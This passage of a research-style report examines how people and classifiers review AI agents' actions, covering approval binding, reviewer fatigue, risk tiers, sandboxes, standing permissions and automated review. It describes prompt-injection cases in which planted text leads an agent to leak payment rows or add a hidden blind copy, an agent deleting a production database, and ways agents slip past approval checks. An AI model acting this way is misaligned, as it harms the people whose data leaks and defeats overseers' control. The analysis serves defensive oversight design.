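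*Provable Authority* (2026) states the principle of binding as "the approver approves a digest, not a screen", where "digest" means a hash. This correctly describes what the software checks, but people can't read a hash, so they decide by what the screen shows. The principle is therefore safe only if trusted software builds the screen from the content that was hashed.

A second device doesn't automatically solve this. Bybit's signers had a separate hardware device but approved the transaction without checking its full details on that device, according to an analyst quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. Many agent systems could use a passkey, a signing key held on the reviewer's phone. Kodathala and colleagues note that a passkey signs the hash but doesn't show what the hash stands for, so the reviewer still relies on the web page. In their experiments, the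 phone added no measurable protection over a trusted confirmation screen on the agent's own machine, though it would matter more if an attacker had taken over that machine.

In the same experiments, Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models review actions using either the agent's own description or a screen built from the recorded call. In one case, the user had asked for a report to go to their boss, and the agent added a blind copy to another address without mentioning it. All 15 models approved when they saw the description, and all 15 refused when they saw the screen built from the call. Across all cases, they caught 30% of the attacks with the description and 98% with the recorded call. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a placeholder in the test material.

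No people took part, and the second figure would be a poor predictor of how people would do. In the approval study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers often approved malicious requests even when they could see the exact arguments, though many of those requests were cumulative violations.

The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* suggests that Bybit might have prevented the loss by previewing the transaction's effect before signing, comparing the raw data with what the interface showed, or delaying large withdrawals. The accounts department could similarly have a second program, independent of the harness, decode the record and display the recipient and attachment. It could also hold outgoing mail for ten minutes, although this would help only if somebody looked at it in the meantime.

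### Scripts, batches and standing approvals

A trustworthy screen and a matching hash are not enough if the record leaves out something that affects the result. Suppose a person approves an agent's request to run `python3 make_report.py`. The hash covers the script's name but not its contents, so the agent could rewrite the script after the approval and the hash would still match.

Adding a hash of the script to the record closes part of this gap. But the script may load other files, download code or read a database, and any of these can change too. If the harness cannot list everything a command depends on, it could run a saved copy in a sandbox without network access. It could instead hold file changes for approval, as the staging area in YoloFS does. The reviewer would then approve what the command had done, so the script's contents would no longer matter much.

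Batches cause a different problem because Article 5 lets a payer approve many payments with one code, which must be specific to the total amount and the specified payees. If a batch sends €900 to one supplier and €100 to another, swapping the two amounts changes neither the total nor the payees, and the wording doesn't clearly require the code to change. A person who submitted a question to the European Banking Authority, which answers queries about the regulation, noted that a batch file might contain thousands of account numbers. *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, another question to the Authority, asked whether the payer has to be made aware of every payee.

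An agent's harness can easily bind an approval to a batch more tightly by hashing the complete list, including every amount. This guarantees that the approved list is the one that runs, but not that anyone read it. A reviewer can still approve four thousand payments after looking only at the total. More cryptography cannot solve the general problem, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls the intent gap: a signed token proves that a key delegated authority, but not that the person intended the particular action.

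Standing approvals go further, because they cover actions the agent has not yet proposed. Two of the research systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, IsolateGPT and GAAP, treat a user's decision as a change of policy and apply it to later requests. This saves the user from answering the same question repeatedly, but later requests may differ in ways the user would have cared about.

Kodathala and colleagues limit such approvals by fixing every argument unless the user explicitly leaves it open within a stated bound. They also give each approval a maximum number of uses and an expiry date. For example, the accounts agent might receive permission to email the auditor, at a fixed address, up to four times this month. The attachment would have to stay open because next week's figures don't exist yet, so the user would need to set a bound on its contents, such as a file of supplier totals with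 no individual payments. If the bound covered only the file name, the agent could send all four thousand rows under an approval the user gave after checking five totals.

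## Why approval turns into routine acceptance

Binding an approval to the exact action achieves little if the reviewer clicks without reading. Anthropic measured how often this happens in an experiment it published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no harm.

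Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its block rate did not change with session length.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other cells follow by subtraction:

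| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The value of combining human approval with the classifier depends on which one makes the final decision. If either can stop a command, together they stop 943, only 6 more than the classifier alone. If the classifier instead refers suspicious commands to a person for the final decision, and people answer as these testers did, the pair stops only 137. People would probably take more care over a command that came with a warning, but the experiment did not test this. This matters for auto mode because it goes back to prompting the user after repeated blocks, which is when the agent keeps trying actions that the classifier flags as dangerous.

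Testers also caught few of the commands that the classifier missed. They refused only 5% of these, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. If testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

These results have several limitations. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the experiment in the post announcing auto mode as the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no code of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in it could do harm. The post does not list the dangerous commands or say how often the classifier would have blocked harmless ones, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The fall from 17% to 5% may also reflect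 differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start.

The 89% is also a poor guide to cumulative violations like the one in `report.csv`, because the planted commands were dangerous on their face.

Anthropic has some evidence from real projects, where users had something to lose. It had a model review sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and grade how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and people who keep manual approval on may be doing riskier work.

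Other studies have found more careful reviewers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry approved or refused every action an agent took in a simulated day. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants refused about 60% of these. This figure may understate their care, because 30 of the 96 unrequested actions they let through were phone calls to the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have welcomed. In the approval study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers with the conventional prompt refused 45% of malicious requests.

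The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but bad requests were also far more common in these two studies. They made up 39% of the actions in Yan's study and half of those in the approval study, while Anthropic's testers saw one in a whole session.

### Rare targets

People are more likely to miss something when it rarely appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual search, where a person looks for a target among other objects. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) drew attention to the effect with a task modelled on airport baggage screening. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

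*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) repeated the experiment with pictures of everyday objects in which participants looked for a tool. The pattern was almost the same. Participants missed 10% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one and 31% when 2% did. Another group, who could press a key to correct their previous answer, missed only 10% of the rare tools, no more than when tools appeared in a tenth of the pictures. Many participants had seen the tool but had already pressed the wrong key.

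A reviewer may also notice the second recipient just after clicking approve. A short delay before the action runs, like the ten-minute hold on outgoing mail, would give the reviewer a chance to cancel. But haste does not explain every miss. Fleck and Mitroff mention a later experiment by Wolfe's group in which people who were penalised for answering too quickly slowed down but still missed many rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses to drifting attention.

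Signal detection theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well people can tell a target from everything else, from the criterion, which is how much evidence they want before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion became stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity hardly changed. This suggests that a reviewer who has seen hundreds of harmless requests may still be able to recognise a dangerous one, but will want more evidence before refusing it.

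Up to a point, this is sensible. Let p be the share of requests that are harmful. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, a reviewer should refuse when

P(evidence | harmful) / P(evidence | harmless) > (1 − p) / p × (cost of a needless refusal / cost of a missed harm)

The left side measures how much more likely the evidence on the screen would be if the request were harmful than if it were harmless. If half of all requests are harmful and both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1, so the reviewer should refuse whenever the evidence points towards harm. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the mistakes are still equally bad, the threshold is 999. But the two mistakes are rarely equally bad. A needless refusal might delay the auditor's email by a few minutes, while approving a harmful request would expose four thousand payments. If the leak is 999 times as bad as the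 delay, the threshold is back at 1, and the reviewer should refuse on the same evidence as if half of all requests were harmful.

Caruso and colleagues also found that the criterion shifted more when participants learned after each answer whether it was right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Approving agent actions may provide similar feedback, because the reviewer clicks approve, the command runs, and nothing bad seems to happen. This feedback may be false, since the firm could take months to learn about a leak. The size of the average shift is uncertain because small studies tended to report larger effects, which can mean that studies with weaker results went unpublished.

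Laboratory targets are also usually more common than one in 1,000. Mitroff and Biggs used data from millions of trials to study much rarer targets in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players in this study found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

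Training does not seem to remove the effect. In a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, summarised in HealthManagement's *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, participants missed 30% of cancers in the clinic but 12% of the same cancers when positive cases were common. However, the evidence from radiology is mixed. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large study that found no significant effect on how accurately readers detected disease. They also point out that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while their own participants took less than three seconds per picture. An agent's reviewer may be closer to those participants, since people in Yan's study spent about eight seconds on each prompt.

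In all these experiments, the target was at least somewhere in the image, which is not true of every approval screen.

### Repetition and trust

Habituation is a weakening response to something that recurs without consequence. It depends on the prompt, not on how many requests are bad. If every request appears in the same box with the same button in the same place, people gradually stop taking in the text. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) and Salerno and colleagues both cite earlier research in which people paid less attention to security warnings as they saw more of them.

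Evidence on coding agents is mostly self-reported by users. Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions in a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. Just under half believed they read requests carefully. The researchers think the 33.6% figure is probably too low, since people may not notice or admit that they have become less careful.

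Automation complacency is the tendency to check a system less when it has worked well before. It comes from the agent's record, not the look of the prompt. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) relates this to what Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system can do alone, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about what it is currently doing, so they are least prepared to step in when it fails.

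Trusting a reliable agent is reasonable. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57% of respondents were more willing to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted from experience or reputation. But an agent's record may stop being relevant without any visible change. Suppose the accounts agent has sent the auditor forty correct reports. On the forty-first occasion, it reads the vendor's note with the planted instructions, so the reviewer can now infer very little about `report.csv` from the agent's good record.

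These causes are hard to tell apart in practice. By the fiftieth prompt, one of Anthropic's testers had seen fifty similar boxes, fifty harmless requests and an agent that had caused no problems. Habituation, rarity and complacency would all reduce refusals, so the fall from 17% to 5% is not evidence for one over the others. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. A redesigned prompt might restore attention for a while, but bad requests would still be just as rare and the agent's record just as good. Adding bad requests as tests would make them seem less rare.

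Telling people about the danger may not help much. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, such as running destructive commands or reading secrets. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said this, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey cannot show that awareness makes people careless, but it suggests that a training course on past incidents would be a weak defence by itself.

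### Reviewing while trying to work

The person approving an agent's actions usually wants to finish some other task, and every prompt interrupts it. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a double role, with the user pursuing a goal while supervising the agent. This is awkward because people monitor automation less closely when busy with other work, according to research that Wu and colleagues cite.

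Reading also uses up the time the agent was supposed to save. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the survey by Wu and colleagues, half the developers said agents reduced their workload but also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. These included tracking changes across several files and reviewing code they had not written.

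Many users respond by getting rid of the prompts. Of the 290 file-misuse reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed, 80 involved automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. About half of active command-line users had also written a rule that allowed some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, for example, which is almost the same as allowing everything.

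### When reading is worth the time

Clicking without reading can look like laziness, but a reviewer may lose more than they gain by reading. Reading a request pays only if

P(harm) × P(catching it) × loss > cost of reading

Suppose a reviewer receives 200 prompts a day, needs 20 seconds to read each one, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. Reading them all takes 67 minutes a day, and a harmful request arrives about once every five working days, so the reviewer spends roughly five and a half hours reading for each harmful request. If the reviewer caught every one, reading would be worthwhile whenever the loss prevented was worth more than that time. Volunteers caught 45% with the conventional prompt, and at that rate each catch takes over twelve hours of reading. Preventing a leak of four thousand payments would probably justify that much reading, but preventing the deletion of a scratch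 file would not.

The chance of catching a harmful request depends heavily on what the screen shows. If prompts as vague as "Send summary to auditor?" let a reviewer catch only one in a hundred harmful requests, the loss from such a request would have to exceed 550 hours of work for reading the prompts to be worthwhile. A reviewer who ignores such prompts has judged them correctly, but may keep the habit when a more informative prompt appears.

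Reviewers also have less to lose from a leak than the firm does. Suppose a reviewer's time is worth $60 an hour, so that reading one request costs 33 cents. A leak would cost the firm $20,000, but it would only give the reviewer an unpleasant week, which they would pay $500 to avoid. If reading catches 45% of harmful requests, reading one request saves the firm an average of $9 and the reviewer about 23 cents. The firm should therefore want the reviewer to read every request, but the reviewer is slightly better off reading none. The people named in the payments may suffer most, and they have no say in whether the requests are read.

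Reading prompts also takes the reviewer's time immediately, while the benefit is only that a leak doesn't happen. If harmful requests arrive at random, more than a third of reviewers who read all 1,000 prompts in a week would find nothing to refuse. Had they approved those prompts without reading them, the outcome would have been the same, and they would have had five and a half more hours for their own work.

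Greater rewards may help somewhat. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal. But when rarity and reward had opposing effects, the effect of rarity was stronger. This suggests that a bonus for catching bad requests would not fully make up for how rarely they appear.

Reviewers do not examine every request equally closely, although the calculation assumes they do. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If most of the harm is in these requests, this is a good use of limited time, and showing fewer of the other prompts would do little harm. But a reviewer who works this way would also skip a harmful request that looks routine, such as the email to the auditor.

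### What the approval rate can show

A high approval rate alone does not show that reviewers approve by reflex. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many click by reflex. But suppose that 30 of 1,000 requests deserve refusal. A careful reviewer who refuses exactly those 30 approves 97%, and so does someone who refuses 30 at random and catches only about one of the bad ones. If only one request in 1,000 deserved refusal, reviewers with a 97% approval rate would have refused at least 29 harmless requests and would seem too strict.

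A change in the rate is also hard to interpret. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93% for Claude Code. The rise to 97% could mean that users became less careful, that the agent made fewer bad requests, or that the harness required approval for different actions.

Nobody can tell a careful reviewer from a careless one without knowing which requests were bad. The planted command is much better evidence than the approval rate because the researchers knew that every tester should have refused it, so each approval was a mistake.

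### Why users reject more plans than prompts

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, but only 3% of its permission prompts. The company sees this as evidence that people scrutinise an agent's proposals when constant requests have not worn them down. That may be true, but several other explanations would also account for the gap.

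One explanation for the gap is that a plan contains many decisions. If users objected to 3% of individual steps and rejected any plan with at least one objectionable step, they would reject about 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97<sup>16</sup> ≈ 0.39) while being exactly as strict about each step as they are about single prompts. The calculation assumes that objections are independent, which is unlikely in practice, but it shows that the gap can arise without any difference in attention.

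Developers also often reject a plan to improve it. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, who described discussing a plan repeatedly with an agent as ordinary work. One asked, for example, why the agent needed two classes. If Anthropic counts a request to keep planning as a rejection, the 39% may include many harmless plans. Refusing a single command is more disruptive because the agent is already working.

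Among the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 65% intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Misunderstandings and poor approaches are easy to see in a plan but hard to see in a single command, so users would reject more plans than commands even if they read both with equal care.

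Wang and colleagues found that most approval prompts in production systems show a raw command on a single line, while plans and previews of file changes give the user much more to judge. This would be a reason to improve the prompts before concluding that people cannot review them. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line changes when reviewing code were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and access to secrets.

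Finally, the people who ask for plans may be more careful than those who don't, or may ask for them mainly on difficult tasks. The same survey suggests that differences between people are only part of the explanation. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But this comparison is based on self-reports, and like the plan figures, it does not show whether prompts get less attention because they are frequent, because they are uninformative or because they seem less important.

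A fairer test would show some users a dangerous step in a plan and others the same step in a single prompt, then compare how many refused. Even if more users refused the step in a plan, reviewing the plan would cover only what the agent intended to do. Some of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues assumed that an agent's work matched its plan, and judged the result by how good the plan had seemed. The accounts agent copied the raw rows into `report.csv` only after it had started work, so even a careful review of its plan would have missed the copying.

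## Choosing which actions a person reviews

Copying the rows was an ordinary file edit, and many agents make such edits without asking. Most systems send only some actions to a reviewer, because people who see hundreds of prompts stop reading them. The rule that selects those actions can fail in two ways: a harmful action may run without review, or it may reach a person who approves it. Leaving aside actions that the system blocks by itself,

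share of harm stopped = share sent to a person × share the person refuses

Asking about everything makes the first share 100% but tends to lower the second. Asking less often helps only if people's greater care makes up for the harmful actions they no longer see. Products often combine several of these rules:

| Selection rule | What the person still decides | What it lets through |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
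| Risk tiers | Actions that are hard to undo or could do great harm | Harm that builds up from minor steps |
| Plan approval | The intended steps | Departures from the plan |
| Bounded batch | A list of actions, or limits on them | A bad item within the limits |
| Sandbox | Where the agent may act, and each request to go further | Damage inside the boundary |
| Standing permission | A whole class of future actions | Later actions that fit the class but not the user's wishes |
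| Automated review | Cases that a model refers to a person | Harm the model misses or the person approves |

### Risk tiers

The Amazon Web Services guide *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes a typical scheme. Read-only operations run without approval, and low-risk writes need one reviewer. Financial transactions, deletions and external communications need stricter approval, such as several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel.

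Software assigns the tier based on the kind of action, the resource it affects, and signals such as the time of day or a sudden rush of requests. AWS advises against leaving this to a language model that reads the request's untrusted content, because planted text could cause the model to rate a dangerous action as low-risk. A model may suggest a tier, but fixed rules should determine the final one.

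Tiers also raise the share of harmful requests among those the reviewer sees. The reviewer in the earlier example sees 200 requests a day, of which one in 1,000 is harmful. Suppose tiers remove 180 of those requests, including a tenth of the harmful ones. The harmful share of the remaining 20 rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, and the reviewer has ten times as long for each. But if the reviewer used to catch 45% of all harmful requests, they must now catch more than half of those they see for the change to help. Research on rare targets suggests that they would catch a larger share, but not how much larger.

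For the accounts agent, a tier for external communications puts the approval prompt in the right place, at the last moment before the harm becomes permanent. However, a safe report and a leak would fall into the same tier. Actions in the lowest tier can also be risky, since the agent picked up the planted instructions by reading a vendor's note.

### Plans, batches and sandboxes

Approving a plan lets a person decide before the agent acts, when changes are easy to make. The plan limits the agent only if the harness compares each later call with it and requests approval again when they differ. The plan for the auditor might allow one file of supplier totals and one email to one address. The harness could then detect the agent copying invoice rows into the file, provided it tracks what goes into the file.

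With a bounded batch, a person approves many similar actions together, within set limits. In a run of 4,000 payments, the limits might be existing suppliers only, at most $2,000 per payment and at most $500,000 in total. The reviewer then knows the most that a mistake could cost, which is useful because reading a sample finds few errors. If 40 of the payments are wrong, a reviewer who reads 20 at random has an 18% chance of seeing at least one of the errors, and would need to read nearly 300 to have a 95% chance.

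A sandbox selects actions for review by where they take effect. OpenAI's Codex, for example, asks for approval only when it needs to cross the sandbox boundary, so nobody has to predict what each command will do. The accounts agent could still copy the invoice rows without approval, because both files are in its workspace.

Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic notes that each new capability needs configuring, and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. Users can avoid some of this work by giving the agent broader access within the sandbox, but then the sandbox protects less. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database during a development task. Wang and colleagues attribute the incident to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to live systems.

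### When to interrupt a long task

Tiers offer little guidance when a task consists of many similar steps, such as adding 30 items to a shopping cart. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat this as a scheduling problem. They ask which steps the agent should pause after to minimize the time the person spends getting the whole task right.

The researchers first watched eight people supervise agents and found a recurring pattern. Users confirm the result at a checkpoint. If it is wrong, they read forward from the start to find the first error, tell the agent how to fix it, and wait while the agent redoes the work from there. In the model, they only have to go back to the last step they confirmed. If each kind of time is the same for every step, the expected time from confirmed step i to the end of the task, with the next checkpoint at step j, is

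T(i, j) = c + P(i, j) × V(j) + Σ Q(i, m) × [(m − i) × d + f + (j − m + 1) × r + V(m − 1)]

- m is the first wrong step, and the sum covers every possibility from i + 1 to j.
- P(i, j) is the chance that all steps from i + 1 to j are right, and Q(i, m) is the chance that the first error is at m.
- c is the time to confirm a checkpoint, d to inspect one step while looking for the error, f to explain the fix, and r for the agent to redo one step.
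- V(j) is the shortest expected time from step j to the end, whichever checkpoint comes next. After the person confirms the last step, it is zero.

The bracketed terms add up the work an error causes: inspecting the steps up to m, explaining the fix, redoing steps m to j, and continuing from the last correct step. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, storing the best next checkpoint for each step.

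Suppose the accounts agent selects this quarter's invoices and then totals them by supplier, and each step succeeds 80% of the time. Let c be 10 seconds, d 5, f 15 and r 60. Once the person has confirmed step 1, only the final check remains:

V(1) = 10 + 0.2 × (5 + 15 + 60 + V(1)), so V(1) = 32.5 seconds

V(1) appears on both sides because the redone step can fail again. Now let A be the expected time for the whole task with a check after each step, and B the time with a check only at the end:

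A = 10 + 0.8 × 32.5 + 0.2 × (5 + 15 + 60 + A), so A = 65 seconds

B = 10 + 0.2 × (5 + 15 + 120 + B) + 0.16 × (10 + 15 + 60 + 32.5), so B = 71 seconds

The extra check saves six seconds. But if each step succeeded 95% of the time, the task would take about 29 seconds with the check and 23 without it, so the agent should not pause.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents doing online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a check only at the end. The checkpoints reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%), and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. Most of the saving came from tasks with early errors, which took about 29% less time. Checkpoints reduced the time by only about 2% when the error was in the middle, and increased it by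 4.5% when the error was near the end.

The saving would probably be smaller with a real agent. Six of each participant's seven runs contained an error, but at the accuracy the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would contain none, and extra checks on those runs would only take up time.

The model minimizes time and does not measure harm. If the second step were to email the report, the model would count a leak only as the minute or two needed to find the mistake and resend the file. The check would also come after the email had gone out. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model counts only time, and they suggest studying mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. The model is better suited to scheduling checks on repairable work between those checkpoints.

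It also assumes that people recognise an error when they check. In the eight-person study, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 runs.

### Rules that users write in advance

Another way to reduce prompts is to let users decide once, in plain language, what an agent may do. Yan's August 2026 study compared this approach with two others. In one group, 34 people were asked to approve each action. For another 44, a model reviewed each action and either allowed it or referred it to the participant. The remaining 35 wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. All 113 participants supervised the same 18 actions, including the 7 that nobody had requested.

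| | Approve every action | Model refers some | User's own rules |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when asked about an unrequested action | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time, including setup | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, the group with its own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than the group that reviewed every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points fewer than the group with the model, but this difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules did not reliably save time compared with reviewing every action.

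The rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left them to decide on each action as it came up. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group, participants approved 133, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked two unrequested actions and no useful ones, but 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". This was a reasonable choice, because they had to set the rule without knowing which cases it would cover.

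These participants may have approved more when asked because people who chose "never" saw no prompts in that category, so the prompts went mostly to more permissive participants. That cannot explain the group's lower overall blocking rate, because the 40% includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment had ended, but the gap was similar among those recruited before then. The day was simulated, with no real money or data at risk. Narrower categories might also have led participants to set more decisive rules.

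Yan suggests that software could propose narrower rules based on a person's repeated decisions, such as allowing messages to one recipient but asking about new ones. It could also preview which actions would prompt the person again under an "ask" rule.

Even a decisive rule may have no effect if the software cannot enforce it. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines security rules in `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions for Claude Code. An automated classifier matched 16.6% of them to a built-in control, and comparison with human judgements showed that this figure was too high. Permission patterns do not inspect file contents, so they cannot enforce a rule such as "never commit secrets". "Summary totals only" also depends on content, so it would rely on the agent's compliance.

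### How standing permissions widen

A permission can cover much more than the request that prompted it. Someone tired of approving one Python script, for example, may allow all Python commands.

Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands. It also reported that 5% had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. It doesn't specify whether these two percentages are of all active users or only of those with a rule. In the first case, nearly half of active users had a rule that lets the agent run almost anything, and in the second, about a quarter did. The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

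Permissions tend to accumulate because approving "always" takes one click, while removing a permission requires someone to remember it. As of April 2026, Wang and colleagues had found no production system with a principled way to narrow permissions after they were granted. Michael and Roesner found no way to permanently revoke folder access in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, except through the operating system or by uninstalling the app. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones kept it.

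AWS recommends limiting each standing permission to a specific command, argument pattern or resource, and letting people review and revoke it. High-risk operations should either be ineligible for standing permission or require confirmation at regular intervals.

Auto mode partly fixes this by ignoring rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run. But the rules stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user changes mode. Someone who switches to manual approval for a delicate task may therefore let every Python command run without review.

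### The case for automated review

Automated review can examine every action that other rules leave undecided, and it isn't subject to fatigue. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier's block rate stayed the same in long sessions while people's fell.

Auto mode first lets through tools that cannot change anything, actions covered by narrow allow rules, and file edits inside the project. The classifier then checks the rest in two stages. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower pass reasons about them. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be considerably higher or lower.

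Whether this is good enough depends on what the user would otherwise do. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, say OpenAI's users had a choice between frequent prompts and full access without oversight. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned prompts off, but arguably a step back for those who review every action carefully.

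The main evidence from real work is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The grading model scored severity from 0 to 10, and "serious" meant at least 7. The gap appeared at every level Anthropic tested.

The main difficulty is selection, because users chose their own mode, the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data, and each rate depends on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, of which 24 contained serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all 24. If they also flagged 976 harmless sessions in auto mode but only 357 with manual approval, the rates would be 2.4% and 6.3% even though the two modes were equally safe. The post gives percentages but not the number of sessions flagged in each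 mode, so readers cannot rule out this explanation.

The grading may also favor auto mode. If the grader and the classifier misjudge the same kinds of action, the grader will miss the harm that the classifier let through. People could check for this by grading a sample without knowing the mode, but the post doesn't mention anyone doing so. The comparison is encouraging for auto mode, but it cannot show that switching modes would reduce harm by more than half.

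### The case against automated review

A model may recognise a dangerous action but misjudge whether the user authorised it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated an earlier remark as consent. For example, one user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) but did not mention a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight reviewer configurations could tell permitted actions from forbidden ones. It paired identical actions with different evidence of permission, such as a refund before and after the user's authority to issue it had ended. Two configurations judged all 160 cases correctly. Another, a filter for harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions.

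Adding a second reviewer did not reliably help. On a separate set of 1,215 requests, the best model wrongly approved one. A second model corrected that error but also refused 171 legitimate requests. A high block rate can also be misleading. When Jing and colleagues asked one small model for a structured report, it gave no usable decision in at least 117 of the 160 cases, and the software blocked all of these even though the model had not judged them.

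A reviewing model may also share the agent's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues argue that planted text that can steer the agent could steer the reviewing model in the same way. Anthropic reduces this risk by removing tool results from the classifier's input, so the classifier also cannot see what is in `report.csv`. The classifier would not check the copying, because it is a file edit inside the project.

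Tests of planted instructions show little about how well the classifier handles them. An outside company commissioned by Anthropic made 720 attempts, and none succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without any review, so the models themselves resisted nearly all of the attacks. A two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier more directly with synthetic attacks. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

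Users often have little control over automated review. Michael and Roesner found that Codex lets users turn it on or off only for all tools at once. In the Claude chatbot, the system sometimes skipped approval for tools set to "Needs approval", and the only way they found to prevent this was to block the tool. Users who cannot see how the automated reviewer decides will also find it hard to know which actions they still need to check themselves.

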